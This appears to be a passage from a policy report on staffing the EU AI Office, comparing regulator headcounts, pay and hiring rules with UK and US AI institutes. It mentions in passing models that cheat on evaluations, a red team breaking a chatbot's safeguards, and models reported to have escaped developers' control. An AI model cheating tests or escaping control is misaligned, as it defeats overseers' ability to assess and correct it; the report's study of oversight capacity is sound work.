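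This does not solve the whole problem, because the knowledge that goes out of date fastest is often the knowledge an evaluator needs most. Someone who learned to test models a few years ago might still give them far too few tokens, or fail to suspect that a model had cheated. NRC rules give an operations inspector who moves to a new site up to two years to complete the training for its reactor design, and resident inspectors take refresher training on their type of reactor every three years. A time horizon that doubles every four months would double nine times in three years.

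Trainees can be useful to a regulator in less than two years. NRC trainees do limited, supervised inspections after some months, and an AI regulator could let its own trainees check model reports against safety frameworks while they learn to run evaluations. It could hold refresher training whenever a developer releases a major model, instead of on a fixed schedule. Staff could spend a few days with the specialists trying to break the model before reading the developer's report.

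## Estimating how many staff are needed and in what mix

Before a regulator can plan training like the NRC's or the banking agencies', it has to decide how many people it needs. It can count the people who do similar work in other industries, or list the tests it has to run and add up the hours. For the AI Office, these methods give estimates from about 20 people to several thousand. Most of that range comes from a few assumptions, some of which are easy to miss.

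### Comparison with other industries

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine auditing regimes. Eight were American, covering aircraft, medical devices, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was the EU's oversight of large online platforms. Stein and colleagues rated each regime's "criticality", which combines the harm to outsiders, the uncertainty of the risks, the cost of checking a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. Public authorities did more of the auditing themselves where criticality was high and a few firms dominated the market.

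They then estimated how many staff a public body would need for advanced AI if it turned out to be that kind of industry. For each regime, they found the government units that audit companies, estimated how many of the staff do this work, and divided that number by the industry's revenue. They multiplied the result by $25 billion, the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024.

| Regime | US auditing staff | Scaled to a $25 billion AI industry | Technical share |
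|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |

The estimate in the aviation row involves a lot of guesswork. The Federal Aviation Administration had 5,140 people in its flight standards service and 1,354 in aircraft certification, but its budget did not split them by task. Stein and colleagues assumed that each service divided its staff equally among its responsibilities, and so arrived at 1,822 auditors. The industry's revenue was about $63 billion, which makes roughly 29 auditors per billion dollars, or 723 for an industry with $25 billion in revenue.

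From these figures, Stein and colleagues concluded that a jurisdiction like the United States or the EU could need hundreds of auditors. They call their numbers "only a first, simplistic estimate" and warn that demand for audits may not track the size of the AI industry. They also did not measure whether the nine regimes work well. Someone using the Minerals Management Service as a benchmark in 2009, for example, would have recommended about as many inspectors per well as the agency had before the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

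The nuclear figure is the largest in the table and the least reliable. Stein and colleagues divided the 40 or so staff who inspect cybersecurity at nuclear plants by what those plants spend on cybersecurity, which they put at $0.36 billion a year. But the $25 billion for AI is the industry's total sales, not its spending on safety. The matching figure for nuclear power would be electricity sales. If those come to about $30 billion a year, which is a rough guess, the same inspectors scale to about 30 people for AI instead of 1,250 or more. The paper's arithmetic is also inconsistent, because 36 inspectors (the exact count) divided by $0.36 billion is 100 per billion dollars, and the paper gives 67.

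A newer revenue figure changes all the results. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects a recent month or quarter over a full year, had passed $40 billion, and Anthropic's had passed $47 billion. These two companies alone earned about 3.5 times as much as the whole industry in the original calculation. The aviation comparison would now call for 2,100 to 3,100 staff, medical devices for 350 to 700, and nuclear cybersecurity for 4,400 to 7,000. (The newer figures count worldwide sales and the older one only American sales, which exaggerates the growth somewhat.)

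The numbers of developers and of models that need testing have hardly changed in the meantime. A model sold to three times as many customers does not need three times as many evaluators. More customers mean more incidents and more harm if something goes wrong, so revenue has some relevance, but applying the aviation ratio would add almost 290 supervisors for each further $10 billion of sales. Revenue is probably a better guide to staffing in aviation, where more sales usually mean more aircraft to inspect.

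The EU case is the closest comparison to the AI Office, although Stein and colleagues left it out of their summary because it was not American. They counted 50 staff overseeing online platforms with revenue of $14 billion, which scales to about 90 for an AI industry with revenue of $25 billion. But the 50 came from a single hiring campaign, and the Commission's platform team later grew to well over a hundred, so the same method would now give at least twice as many.

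### Counting the tests

The alternative is to start from the work. If a regulator assesses *m* models a year for *r* risks, with *a* testers per risk, each assessment takes *w* weeks, and a full-time employee works *y* weeks a year, it needs

staff = (m × r × a × w) / y

Two of these numbers have a source. Stein and colleagues assume that up to a dozen auditors may be needed to collect and elicit evidence about a single threat. The Commission's guidance, as The Next Web reported, names four systemic risks. The other numbers here are assumptions: ten models a year, six weeks per assessment and 44 working weeks a year. Together they give

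(10 × 4 × 12 × 6) / 44 = 2,880 / 44 ≈ 65

or about 65 full-time testers.

Ten models a year is plausible for now. When independent experts drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, they assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have to follow it, according to a statement by its chairs and vice-chairs in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Ten developers with one major model each would produce ten assessments. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

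| Assumption | Value used | Staff with a lower value | Staff with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models a year | 10 | 33 (5 models) | 131 (20 models) |
| Risks tested | 4 | 33 (2 risks) | 98 (6 risks) |
| Testers per risk | 12 | 22 (4 testers) | 136 (25 testers) |
| Weeks per assessment | 6 | 33 (3 weeks) | 131 (12 weeks) |
| Working weeks a year | 44 | 80 (36 weeks) | 60 (48 weeks) |

If everyone spends a day a week on training, roughly 36 weeks remain for other work, so a new regulator should probably plan for 80 testers rather than 65.

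The number of models could change far more than the table allows. The same chairs warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations may soon capture hundreds of models that are no longer at the frontier. A hundred full assessments a year would take about 655 testers. The Commission can avoid needing that many by raising the threshold or by letting developers show quickly that a model above it does not pose systemic risk. Either change would do more to keep the workload manageable than any realistic amount of hiring.

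The office can also rely on the developer's documents instead of testing every model itself, unless the documents leave doubts or the Scientific Panel raises an alert. Suppose it fully tests two models a year and, for each of the other eight, assigns four people per risk to study the documents for three weeks. The work then falls from 2,880 person-weeks to 960, or about 22 full-time staff. This option needs the fewest staff, but it depends most on whether they can recognise a weak test, because nobody repeats the developer's work on those eight models.

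Stein and colleagues also asked people who audit advanced AI how much work one model would take. Eleven people from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits answered. If the risks proved serious, they expected each of four kinds of test to take 10 to 100 people a month. The tests were red-teaming by experts (attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour), elicitation of the model's abilities and tendencies, studies of how people use it, and studies of its effects on society. For ten models a year, that comes to about 40 to 400 staff, counting a 44-week working year as ten months. This range is too wide because it adds up all the low answers and all the high ones, and the experts probably didn't err in the same direction on every test. They expected judging the results to take 3 to 20 people a month per model, so a regulator that only judged other people's tests might manage ten models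 a year with 3 to 20 full-time staff.

The estimate of 65 is near the bottom of the experts' range, even though it uses the paper's upper figure of a dozen testers per threat. The range and the per-threat figure are hard to reconcile, and both date from the first half of 2024, when people had much less experience of testing AI agents. Since then, automated tests may have reduced some of the work, while longer tasks and models that cheat have made other parts slower. It is not clear which effect is larger.

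The work also arrives unevenly, which an annual average does not show. Each full assessment occupies 48 people for six weeks, so a team of 65 can assess only one model at a time. If two developers release models in the same month, the office needs 96 testers or has to delay one assessment. The AI Act does not require developers to wait for the office before they start selling, so people will use the delayed model before the regulator has tested it.

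### Technical staff and everyone else

The figure of 65 covers only testers. It excludes the lawyers, case handlers and managers who turn a test result into an order, and the staff who inspect developers' security, investigate incidents or follow what is happening at the frontier. The chairs of the safety chapter were particularly worried about this last task. They found the AI Office's staff exceptional but so busy with urgent deadlines that it was nobody's job to study where the technology was heading, and they recommended a separate foresight unit.

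Dividing the number of testers by the technical share of staff gives an estimate of the regulator's total size. If the 65 testers were 90% of the staff, the top of the range for aviation and medical devices, the regulator would have 72 people. At 70% it would have 93, and at 50%, the middle of the nuclear range, it would have 130. Transformer counted about 90 technical staff out of 250 at the UK's AISI, or 36%, which would mean about 180 people. AISI does research and does not enforce a law, so its mix may be a poor guide, but it is the only body in this comparison that spends most of its time on frontier models.

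These shares are also less precise than they look. For power grids, Stein and colleagues found that eight of the ten kinds of job on the energy regulator's careers page were technical and put the share at 80%, as if the regulator hired equally for each kind. For aviation, they counted everyone in the agency's two safety-staff categories as technical. Their table therefore classifies employees by job and gives little information about previous experience in the industry.

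The mix also depends on how much testing the regulator does itself. Stein and colleagues argue that regulators who examine complex products directly need mostly technical staff, while those who oversee private auditors can employ more generalists. Their figures only partly support this. The SEC staff who oversee credit rating agencies are at most 20% technical, but the few who oversee company auditors are 70% to 90% technical. The staff who oversee power-grid audits are also 70% to 90% technical, apparently because they still need to understand power grids.

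If the AI Office tests models itself, a reasonable estimate is that half to three quarters of the people who supervise developers should be in technical jobs. With 65 testers, that gives a total of about 90 to 130. The rest would mostly be lawyers and case handlers. The office probably could not do without them, because a regulator with 65 testers and three lawyers would find many problems but be unable to finish cases.

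### The numbers people have proposed

Several people have proposed a size for the AI Office, but their numbers cover different groups of staff. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, proposed the highest number. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) wrote that the office's compliance and safety units should together have over 200 staff by the end of 2025. In support, he pointed out that the British institute already had over 150 people and no law to enforce, and that the Commission had promised 200 for its Digital Services Act team, but he did not calculate his figure from a list of tasks.

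Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units employed 71 people when enforcement began in August 2026. The 40 or so posts planned for 2027 would bring the total to about 110, a little over half of what Voss wanted two years earlier.

The figures of 100 and 200 are usually attributed to Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, who both helped lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter. The source is a statement that all the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs published in July 2025, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. It calls for 100 staff in the AI safety unit and 200 in the "full implementation team" for the AI Act. It credits both numbers to "a group of AI experts", so Bengio and Schaake endorsed the figures with their colleagues but did not come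 up with them. Their 200 is also not quite the same as Voss's, because a full implementation team could include people outside the two units.

Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. The recommendation is for a task rather than a unit, so it probably covers the safety unit and part of the compliance unit. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish article published by Dagens PS in August 2026, cites the AI researcher Théophile Touzet's estimate that about 35 people work on the most capable models, and adds that the job will probably take more than 150.

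| Proposal | Staff wanted | Whom the number covers | Closest figure for August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voss | over 200 by the end of 2025 | Compliance and safety units | 71 |
| Chairs of the safety chapter | 100 | Safety unit | about 37 |
| Chairs of the safety chapter | 200 | Everyone implementing the AI Act | at least 71 |
| Pour Demain | at least 160 by 2030 | Supervision of general-purpose models | between 37 and 71 |
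| Dagens PS | over 150 | Supervision of the most capable models | about 35 |

The chairs' proposal of 100 people for the safety unit falls within the 90 to 130 that ten full assessments a year would take. The other four proposals are larger but don't look unreasonable. The compliance unit also has work unrelated to testing frontier models. Christoph notes that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, adds more by making the office the only supervisor of AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms. The 53 extra staff that the office wanted in 2025 would not all have tested frontier models. According to Bertuzzi, they were for this kind of centralised enforcement and for running a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out products under supervision.

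The current staff look too few for ten full assessments a year. If all 37 people in the safety unit did nothing but test models, they could complete five or six. They could probably complete two full assessments and read the documents for the other eight, if they had enough of the right experience.

### Why the number of staff doesn't settle the question of experience

The calculations so far treat every week of work as equal. But a team of twelve that gives a model too few tokens during testing will use as many person-weeks as an experienced team of the same size, and will report that the model is safer than it is. The inexperienced team may even look more efficient, because it sees no reason to keep testing after the model first fails a task.

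Staff also can't easily switch from working on one risk to another. A safety unit of 100 with 70 cybersecurity experts could reach the chairs' target and still have nobody free to test for biological risks. This is a practical concern for the AI Office because the present unit's technical staff lean towards cybersecurity.

Suppose that each team of twelve testers needs at least three people who have elicited dangerous abilities from a frontier model before, and that the other nine can learn from them. Testing all four risks at once, with one team per risk, then takes twelve experienced people. If the office has only six, it can test only two risks at a time, even if it grows from 40 staff to 200 by hiring lawyers and administrators.

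## Recruiting specialists under public pay and hiring rules

Few people have experience eliciting dangerous capabilities from frontier models, and AI companies want to hire them too. The EU's AI Office has to compete for them under the same employment rules that cover the EU's translators and accountants. The British and American governments have loosened their rules for this kind of work, with mixed results.

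### One applicant and the July 2026 call

Imagine a Portuguese computer scientist in London who tests language models for a small security company. She wants one of the 40 or so contract posts that the European Commission advertised in July 2026, and applies as a technology specialist. Candidates for that profile should fit at least one of ten sub-profiles or offer a mix of skills:

- machine learning, including the training of large models
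- software engineering for AI
- research on AI's effects on society, through experiments and surveys
- AI security, from protecting a model's weights to assessing its hacking ability
- AI safety, including model evaluations, safeguards and ways around them
- management of technical projects
- auditing of AI systems against legal requirements
- a particular risk, such as loss of control or biological weapons
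- computing infrastructure
- forecasting and quantitative analysis

Her work fits the AI safety and AI security sub-profiles. The call does not require her to have worked for an AI developer, and it sets no minimum years of experience for technology specialists, although legal officers and paralegals need at least two. This is sensible because a doctorate or a few years at a security firm can be as good a preparation as a job at OpenAI. But a project manager or a forecaster could also fill a "technology specialist" post without having tested a model, so the number of specialists the office hires in 2027 won't show how many can run an evaluation.

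The candidate must be an EU citizen, and she must have a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. English counts, so the language rule excludes few Europeans who work in AI. The citizenship rule would exclude her British, American and Indian colleagues.

To be eligible for selection, applicants must send a form to the AI Office's department and also register with the European Personnel Selection Office, which runs recruitment tests for the EU institutions. After the 8 September deadline, the Commission searches its list of applicants each time a post falls vacant. It may invite the best matches to an interview, a multiple-choice test for contract staff, or both. Applicants must pass the test before they can start work, but passing doesn't guarantee them a job.

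The jobs aren't certain either. They depend on the EU's budget for 2027 and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment. The posts would open during 2027, so she could wait from about four months to more than a year. Any offer would be for one year in Brussels and could be extended to six years in total.

### Where the AI Office loses candidates

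Pay is the most obvious obstacle. Transformer found that the AI Office's adverts in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, or roughly 46,000 to 101,000 euros. EU staff pay a progressive EU tax on their salaries, with a top rate of 45%, instead of national income tax, and people who move to Belgium for the job normally get an expatriation allowance of 16%. Take-home pay would therefore be better than an applicant might expect from the gross figure. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector.

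Technical workers at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year, usually with much of it in shares. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, to manage its work on dangerous abilities in its models, at a salary of $555,000 plus shares. That is a senior post, but the top of the AI Office's pay range is less than a quarter of that salary. The Commission also has little room to negotiate. Under EU law, contract agents in the graduate group can start in only three grades, and the choice of grade depends on their qualifications and experience, not on competing offers.

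Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute. The AI Office is also under pressure to balance its staff among the 27 member states. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thinks this balance is an unwritten political wish and not a legal requirement, but it can still slow a choice between two good candidates from the same country. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a think tank, says that few AI experts are European, and that European experts often move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

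The Commission does not appear to publish how many candidates it loses at each stage. An invented example shows why it would be useful to know. Suppose that 1,000 people in the world could do the job well. Of these, 30% are EU citizens, 20% of the citizens would accept the pay, half of those would live in Brussels, and two thirds of the rest are still available when the offer arrives. That leaves

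1,000 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.67 ≈ 20

people. If higher pay doubled the share who would accept, the office could choose from 40. Letting people work elsewhere would have the same effect, and dropping the citizenship rule would give 67, if other nationalities were equally willing. Because the losses multiply, a change that costs almost nothing can help as much as an expensive one.

### How the British institute built its team

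The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff a civil service salary plus a "technical talent allowance". According to its *Careers* page, the allowance is part of normal pay and staff can spend it as they like. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to a copy of an AISI advert on Jobs Radar. The largest package in adverts from 2025 combined a base salary of £68,770 with a larger allowance of £76,230. AISI also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension.

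Even £145,000, about $195,000, is far less than an AI company would pay. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages for what some call a government "tour of duty". The allowance probably matters because it helps people with London rent or a mortgage afford to take the job, but it can't be the main attraction for those who could earn ten times as much.

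The AI Security Institute (AISI) offers specialists interesting work and the means to do it. It was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who studied at Harvard, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco and heads its red team. His team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. AISI has £66 million a year in funding and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, according to its *About* page.

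Davies could not have taken an equivalent job at the AI Office, because he is American. For technical roles, AISI can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, but its non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Some work also needs security vetting, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, or more than ten for the highest clearance. A specialist who has just moved to the UK may therefore be able to test a model's safeguards but not see intelligence about who might attack them.

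The institute also tests candidates on work similar to the job. Applicants for technical roles send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments (such as a coding exercise), and have two to four interviews. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had deliberately set it up free of much of Westminster's bureaucracy.

In May 2024, AISI had just over 30 researchers. The AI Office recruited 27 technology specialists that year, though not all of them worked on frontier models. By August 2025, AISI's technical staff had grown to about 90. AISI now says only that it has recruited "over 100", so its growth may have slowed or the number may be out of date. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the whole institute had "roughly 100 employees", but it was probably counting only technical staff. AISI does not seem to have published a total since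 August 2025, when it had about 250 staff.

AISI has trouble keeping people too. Its careers page lists Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind, as a former chief scientist and the Oxford professor Yarin Gal as a former research director. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September 2026 and took on a second role as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In October, AISI's *Current openings* page listed eight jobs, but at least four of them, including one for a research director, only invited expressions of interest. An institute that recruits people for tours of duty has to keep replacing them, and the ones with the best outside offers may leave soonest.

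The government seems satisfied with the results. In October 2026 it promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

### American hiring powers and what happened to the staff

The American counterpart began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department. Like AISI, it tests models but has no legal power over their developers.

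The centre's hiring rules are in some ways the loosest of the three. NIST has advertised a technical staff job there under "direct-hire authority", a power for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. Managers can choose any qualified applicant without ranking them all or giving preference to military veterans. Applicants need a year of relevant technical experience at the right level, and a degree cannot replace it. The EU, by contrast, normally requires a degree for its graduate contract posts, which can exclude a self-taught hacker. The centre pays according to performance and can extend appointments to four years without a new competition.

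A serious deterrent in the same notice is that new staff may have to serve a trial year, after which they lose their jobs unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". The centre also employs only US citizens, according to NIST, and expects them to work in person. However, it has offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco, so a researcher from a Californian AI company can join without moving.

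Special hiring powers brought AI experts into the federal government quickly. Lawfare reports that by October 2024 a hiring drive under President Biden had recruited 250 AI practitioners across the government, with plans for hundreds more. But recent recruits have little job protection. In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST's probationary employees, mostly people in their first year or two, expected to lose their jobs, which would gut the AI Safety Institute. Lawfare put the planned dismissals at 497.

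The dismissals that followed in early March were much smaller. Axios (2025) counted 73 people, 42 of them in offices that handle semiconductor subsidies, and none of them technical staff. The government therefore did not fire its AI testers in that round, although people often claim it did. The threat of dismissal may still have discouraged applicants, since any new institute consists largely of recent recruits.

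In April 2026, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Officials had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, which cites the Washington Post. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST became acting director. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. By November, the centre had lost more staff and still had no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

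CAISI, the American centre, also had very little money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its funding for 2026 at about $15 million, including part of a loan, and its staff at less than a third of AISI's, or fewer than about 80 people if AISI still had about 250. Its regular budget was $10 million, which would pay 50 people $200,000 each and leave nothing for pensions, offices or computers.

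Transformer described the centre's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. But the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published for their new models listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from the American centre. This is a rough measure, because the centre may have reported weaknesses privately, and in June the administration had stopped it from publishing its assessments. Still, it suggests that good people are not enough without money and the freedom to report what they find.

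Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the centre needed more resources to bring in talented people for tours of duty. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, a bill before the House of Representatives would give the centre $20 million a year, but the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre would need closer to $100 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends at least $84 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an enlarged centre would need $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up. AISI's £66 million (nearly $90 million) falls within that annual range.

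Some of the federal government's other hiring powers don't reach the people it most needs. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) looked at ways to bring in experts quickly during a national security crisis. One law lets agencies borrow employees from universities, nonprofits and other governments, but not from for-profit companies, which rules out the frontier developers. Agencies can appoint people from those companies as consultants, but consultants may not do work that regular employees already do. Special hiring powers can also expire. A bill summarised in congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts until 2035.

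### Special pay at regulators that enforce the law

AISI and the American centre only test and advise. American financial regulators, which enforce the law, have had special pay powers for much longer. In 1989, after hundreds of savings banks had failed, Congress freed the main banking regulators from the ordinary federal pay scale. It also told them to keep their pay comparable so that they wouldn't bid against each other for examiners. Fees and insurance premiums from banks cover most of the cost.

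The SEC at first could not match the banking regulators' pay. Congress's auditors reported in 2001 that about a third of the SEC's staff had left between 1998 and 2000, and that low pay was one of the main reasons. A law passed in January 2002 let the agency match the banking regulators. Turnover fell over the next few years, but share prices had crashed and Wall Street was hiring less, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from higher pay.

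Two to three years after the SEC raised pay, its managers didn't use the experts they already had, and the agency failed to catch Madoff's fraud. The FDIC's recent shortage of examiners shows that special pay doesn't guarantee a full staff.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 gave the FDA an even more generous power, at a time when the agency had hundreds of unfilled scientific posts. The FDA can appoint scientists and technical experts without the usual competition and pay them up to $400,000, the president's salary. This addresses both low pay and slow hiring, and it applies to people who decide whether a company can sell its product. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2022 that the FDA still needed to plan its workforce across the whole agency. No published evaluation seems to show how many of the FDA's later recruits would have refused an ordinary federal salary.

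### What the AI Office could change

AISI's top package is worth about 165,000 euros, about 64,000 more than the top of the AI Office's range. Paying 40 specialists that difference would cost about 2.6 million euros a year. Raising their salaries from $120,000 to $1 million each would cost about $35 million a year. AISI's experience suggests that a government can pay the smaller increase and still attract some people who could earn far more elsewhere, though it may not keep them for long.

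| Change | Likely cost | What would have to change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's top pay for 40 specialists | About 2.6 million euros a year | The EU's employment rules, or more use of better-paid temporary posts | AISI's growth, and lower turnover at the SEC after 2002 |
| Hiring non-EU citizens | Very little | A Commission decision for each exception | AISI recruits worldwide, but nobody has isolated the effect |
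| Faster offers | More recruiting staff | Internal procedures | Candidates took other jobs while they waited |
| An office outside Brussels | Rent and travel | An internal decision and money for it | CAISSI's San Francisco office, but no data on its effect |
| A longer first contract | Less freedom to cut staff | Commission practice up to six years, EU law beyond that | Weak, as many AISI and CAISSI staff also stay only a few years |
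| More computing power and earlier access to models | Perhaps tens of millions of euros a year | The budget, and agreements with developers about early access | AISI advertises both, and its staff accept much lower pay |

Pay is the hardest of these to change by law. To raise the grades and salaries of contract agents, the European Parliament and the member states would have to amend a regulation, and other EU staff would probably ask for the same treatment. The Commission could avoid this by offering temporary-agent posts, which use the higher pay scale of permanent officials. But these posts count towards a staff limit in the EU budget, so the AI Office would have to get them from other departments.

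EU law is less strict about citizenship than the call suggests. The EU's employment rules allow the Commission to authorise exceptions for contract staff, so it could hire a British or American evaluator without new legislation. Member states might object to giving a non-EU citizen access to a developer's secrets, and the Commission would have to vet such recruits carefully. It could limit the exceptions to a few posts for people who have tested frontier models, since the EU already has plenty of qualified lawyers and project managers.

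Shortening the wait for an offer would probably achieve the most for the money. The Commission could hold the test and interviews in the same month and make offers before the budget is final, conditional on funding. A candidate with an offer from an AI company might still refuse, but she could compare the two offers before deciding.

Computing power costs the most, and its effect on recruitment is the hardest to separate from its effect on the work. An evaluator who gives up a large salary to join the AI Office and then cannot run long tests is doing worse research than before. The office needs the computers for its evaluations anyway, so it shouldn't count their whole cost as a recruitment expense.

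### Whether AISI's methods suit a regulator

Uuk told Transformer that many people at AISI may work entirely on advanced models and "are not even part of a regulatory environment". AISI's researchers choose interesting problems and often publish what they find. A specialist at the AI Office may have to spend months documenting one test so that it holds up in court, and may never publish the result. Companies cooperate with AISI voluntarily and often thank it for finding weaknesses, but they are unlikely to thank an office that can fine them. Some of the AI Office's staff may want to work for those companies later.

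These differences probably do make the AI Office less attractive to some researchers, but they don't explain the whole gap in recruitment. The salary scale, the citizenship rule and the months of waiting would put off the same people even if the office only did research. The SEC and the FDA enforce the law too, and Congress still thought special pay powers would help them recruit. Uuk himself found it hard to understand why the AI Office was so much less ambitious than AISI.

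Enforcement powers may even attract some candidates. artificialintelligenceact.eu's guide for potential recruits, *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024), gives the power to make developers correct or recall a model as a reason to choose the office over a safety institute. Staff have moved in both directions between AISI and the AI Office. Someone who has seen a company ignore a test result might well accept more paperwork in return for the power to act on such results.

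Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a central government regulator can adapt fast enough. He proposes that government authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that choose to take part. These bodies could pay market salaries, but the government would still have to recruit, on public pay, people who could tell a good certifier from a bad one.

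## Using outside experts and the limits of relying on them

An AI regulator can draw on people it doesn't employ. NHTSA had NASA engineers examine Toyota's electronics, and the EU's AI Office has a panel of 60 experts, money for contractors and the legal right to appoint outside evaluators. Independent researchers have been working inside Anthropic since October 2026, and OpenAI has agreed to something similar. Outside help makes it easier for generalists to run a regulator, provided someone on the staff can tell good advice from bad.

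### The Scientific Panel

The European Commission appointed the members of the AI Act's Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The members listed in CorCom's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* include Yoshua Bengio, former OpenAI employees Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, and Alessandro Abate, whom the Commission made its lead scientific adviser two months later. Most of the others work at universities.

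The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". Members can do this if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it belongs in the systemic-risk category, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lays down the procedure:

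1. A majority of all members, 31 of the 60, vote for the alert and give their reasons.
2. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model, order corrective measures or close the matter.
3. If the office acts, one panel member as rapporteur and two as contributors advise the Commission on the measures.

Suppose the panel has eight specialists in biological risk, and all of them conclude that a model could help someone make a weapon. To issue an alert, they would need a majority, which means persuading 23 colleagues who know less about the subject. A rapporteur who wants to see the developer's unpublished test results needs the support of 20 members, and the AI Office can still refuse. Even if it agrees, only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read the documents, so most members would vote on the alert without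 seeing them. The majority rule protects companies from a hasty minority, and the AI Office can open an evaluation without an alert if a developer's information is insufficient.

The two-week deadline is a problem for an office of generalists. Under the regulation, panel members can advise on measures once the office has decided to act, but the office's own staff have to make that decision.

Panel members also have other jobs. The Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so they would be unpaid for any alert they prepared on their own initiative. If each member gave two days a month, the panel would supply 1,440 days of work a year, about the same as six or seven full-time employees. That much time is useful for advice but far too little to test ten models.

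The panel's most practical contribution so far has been to help the AI Office write its requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Members did this after a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. By late November the panel was still working out the scope of its first projects, and the Commission's account mentions no alert.

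The regulation bars serving members from working for an AI developer or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also publish their interests. It is less clear how the rule applies when a member's employer has such a contract. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, is on the panel. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* described him in December 2024 as chief executive of Apollo Research, which now has an agreement to assess OpenAI's models. This doesn't show that he has done anything wrong. The Commission can assign other members to tasks that concern OpenAI, but few people know this field well, and many of them work for organisations that need the developers' cooperation.

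### Contractors, foreign institutes and loans

The Commission can appoint outside experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model under Article 92. It can also buy help in advance. In July 2025 it invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety worth about 9 million euros, divided into six lots. Five lots each covered one type of risk: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and broader risks to society. The sixth was for software to run tests on AI agents.

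At 150,000 euros per person per year, 9 million euros would pay for 60 person-years of work, or ten per lot. The real number is lower because contractors also have to cover computers, offices and profit. Ten full assessments a year would need about 65 testers, so the money would not pay for one year of full testing. It is better suited to preparing methods that the office's staff can use later.

Contractors can hire quickly, pay market salaries and employ Americans. But a contract describes the work that seemed necessary when the parties signed it. If a new kind of cheating appears halfway through, someone at the AI Office has to recognise that the contractor should now do something else.

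The UK's AISI could help the EU's AI Office with methods more easily than with evidence. A company may show AISI a weakness because AISI can't fine it, and might show less if it expected the details to reach the AI Office. The AI Office can use what AISI publishes, but it can't require AISI's staff to help, and they are busy with their own government's questions.

Member states can lend staff too. A national official usually comes to the Commission for up to four years while the home employer keeps paying the salary. This could work well for cybersecurity, where several countries have large agencies. It is less promising for frontier model evaluation, because few national officials have done any and their governments need them for their own AI authorities.

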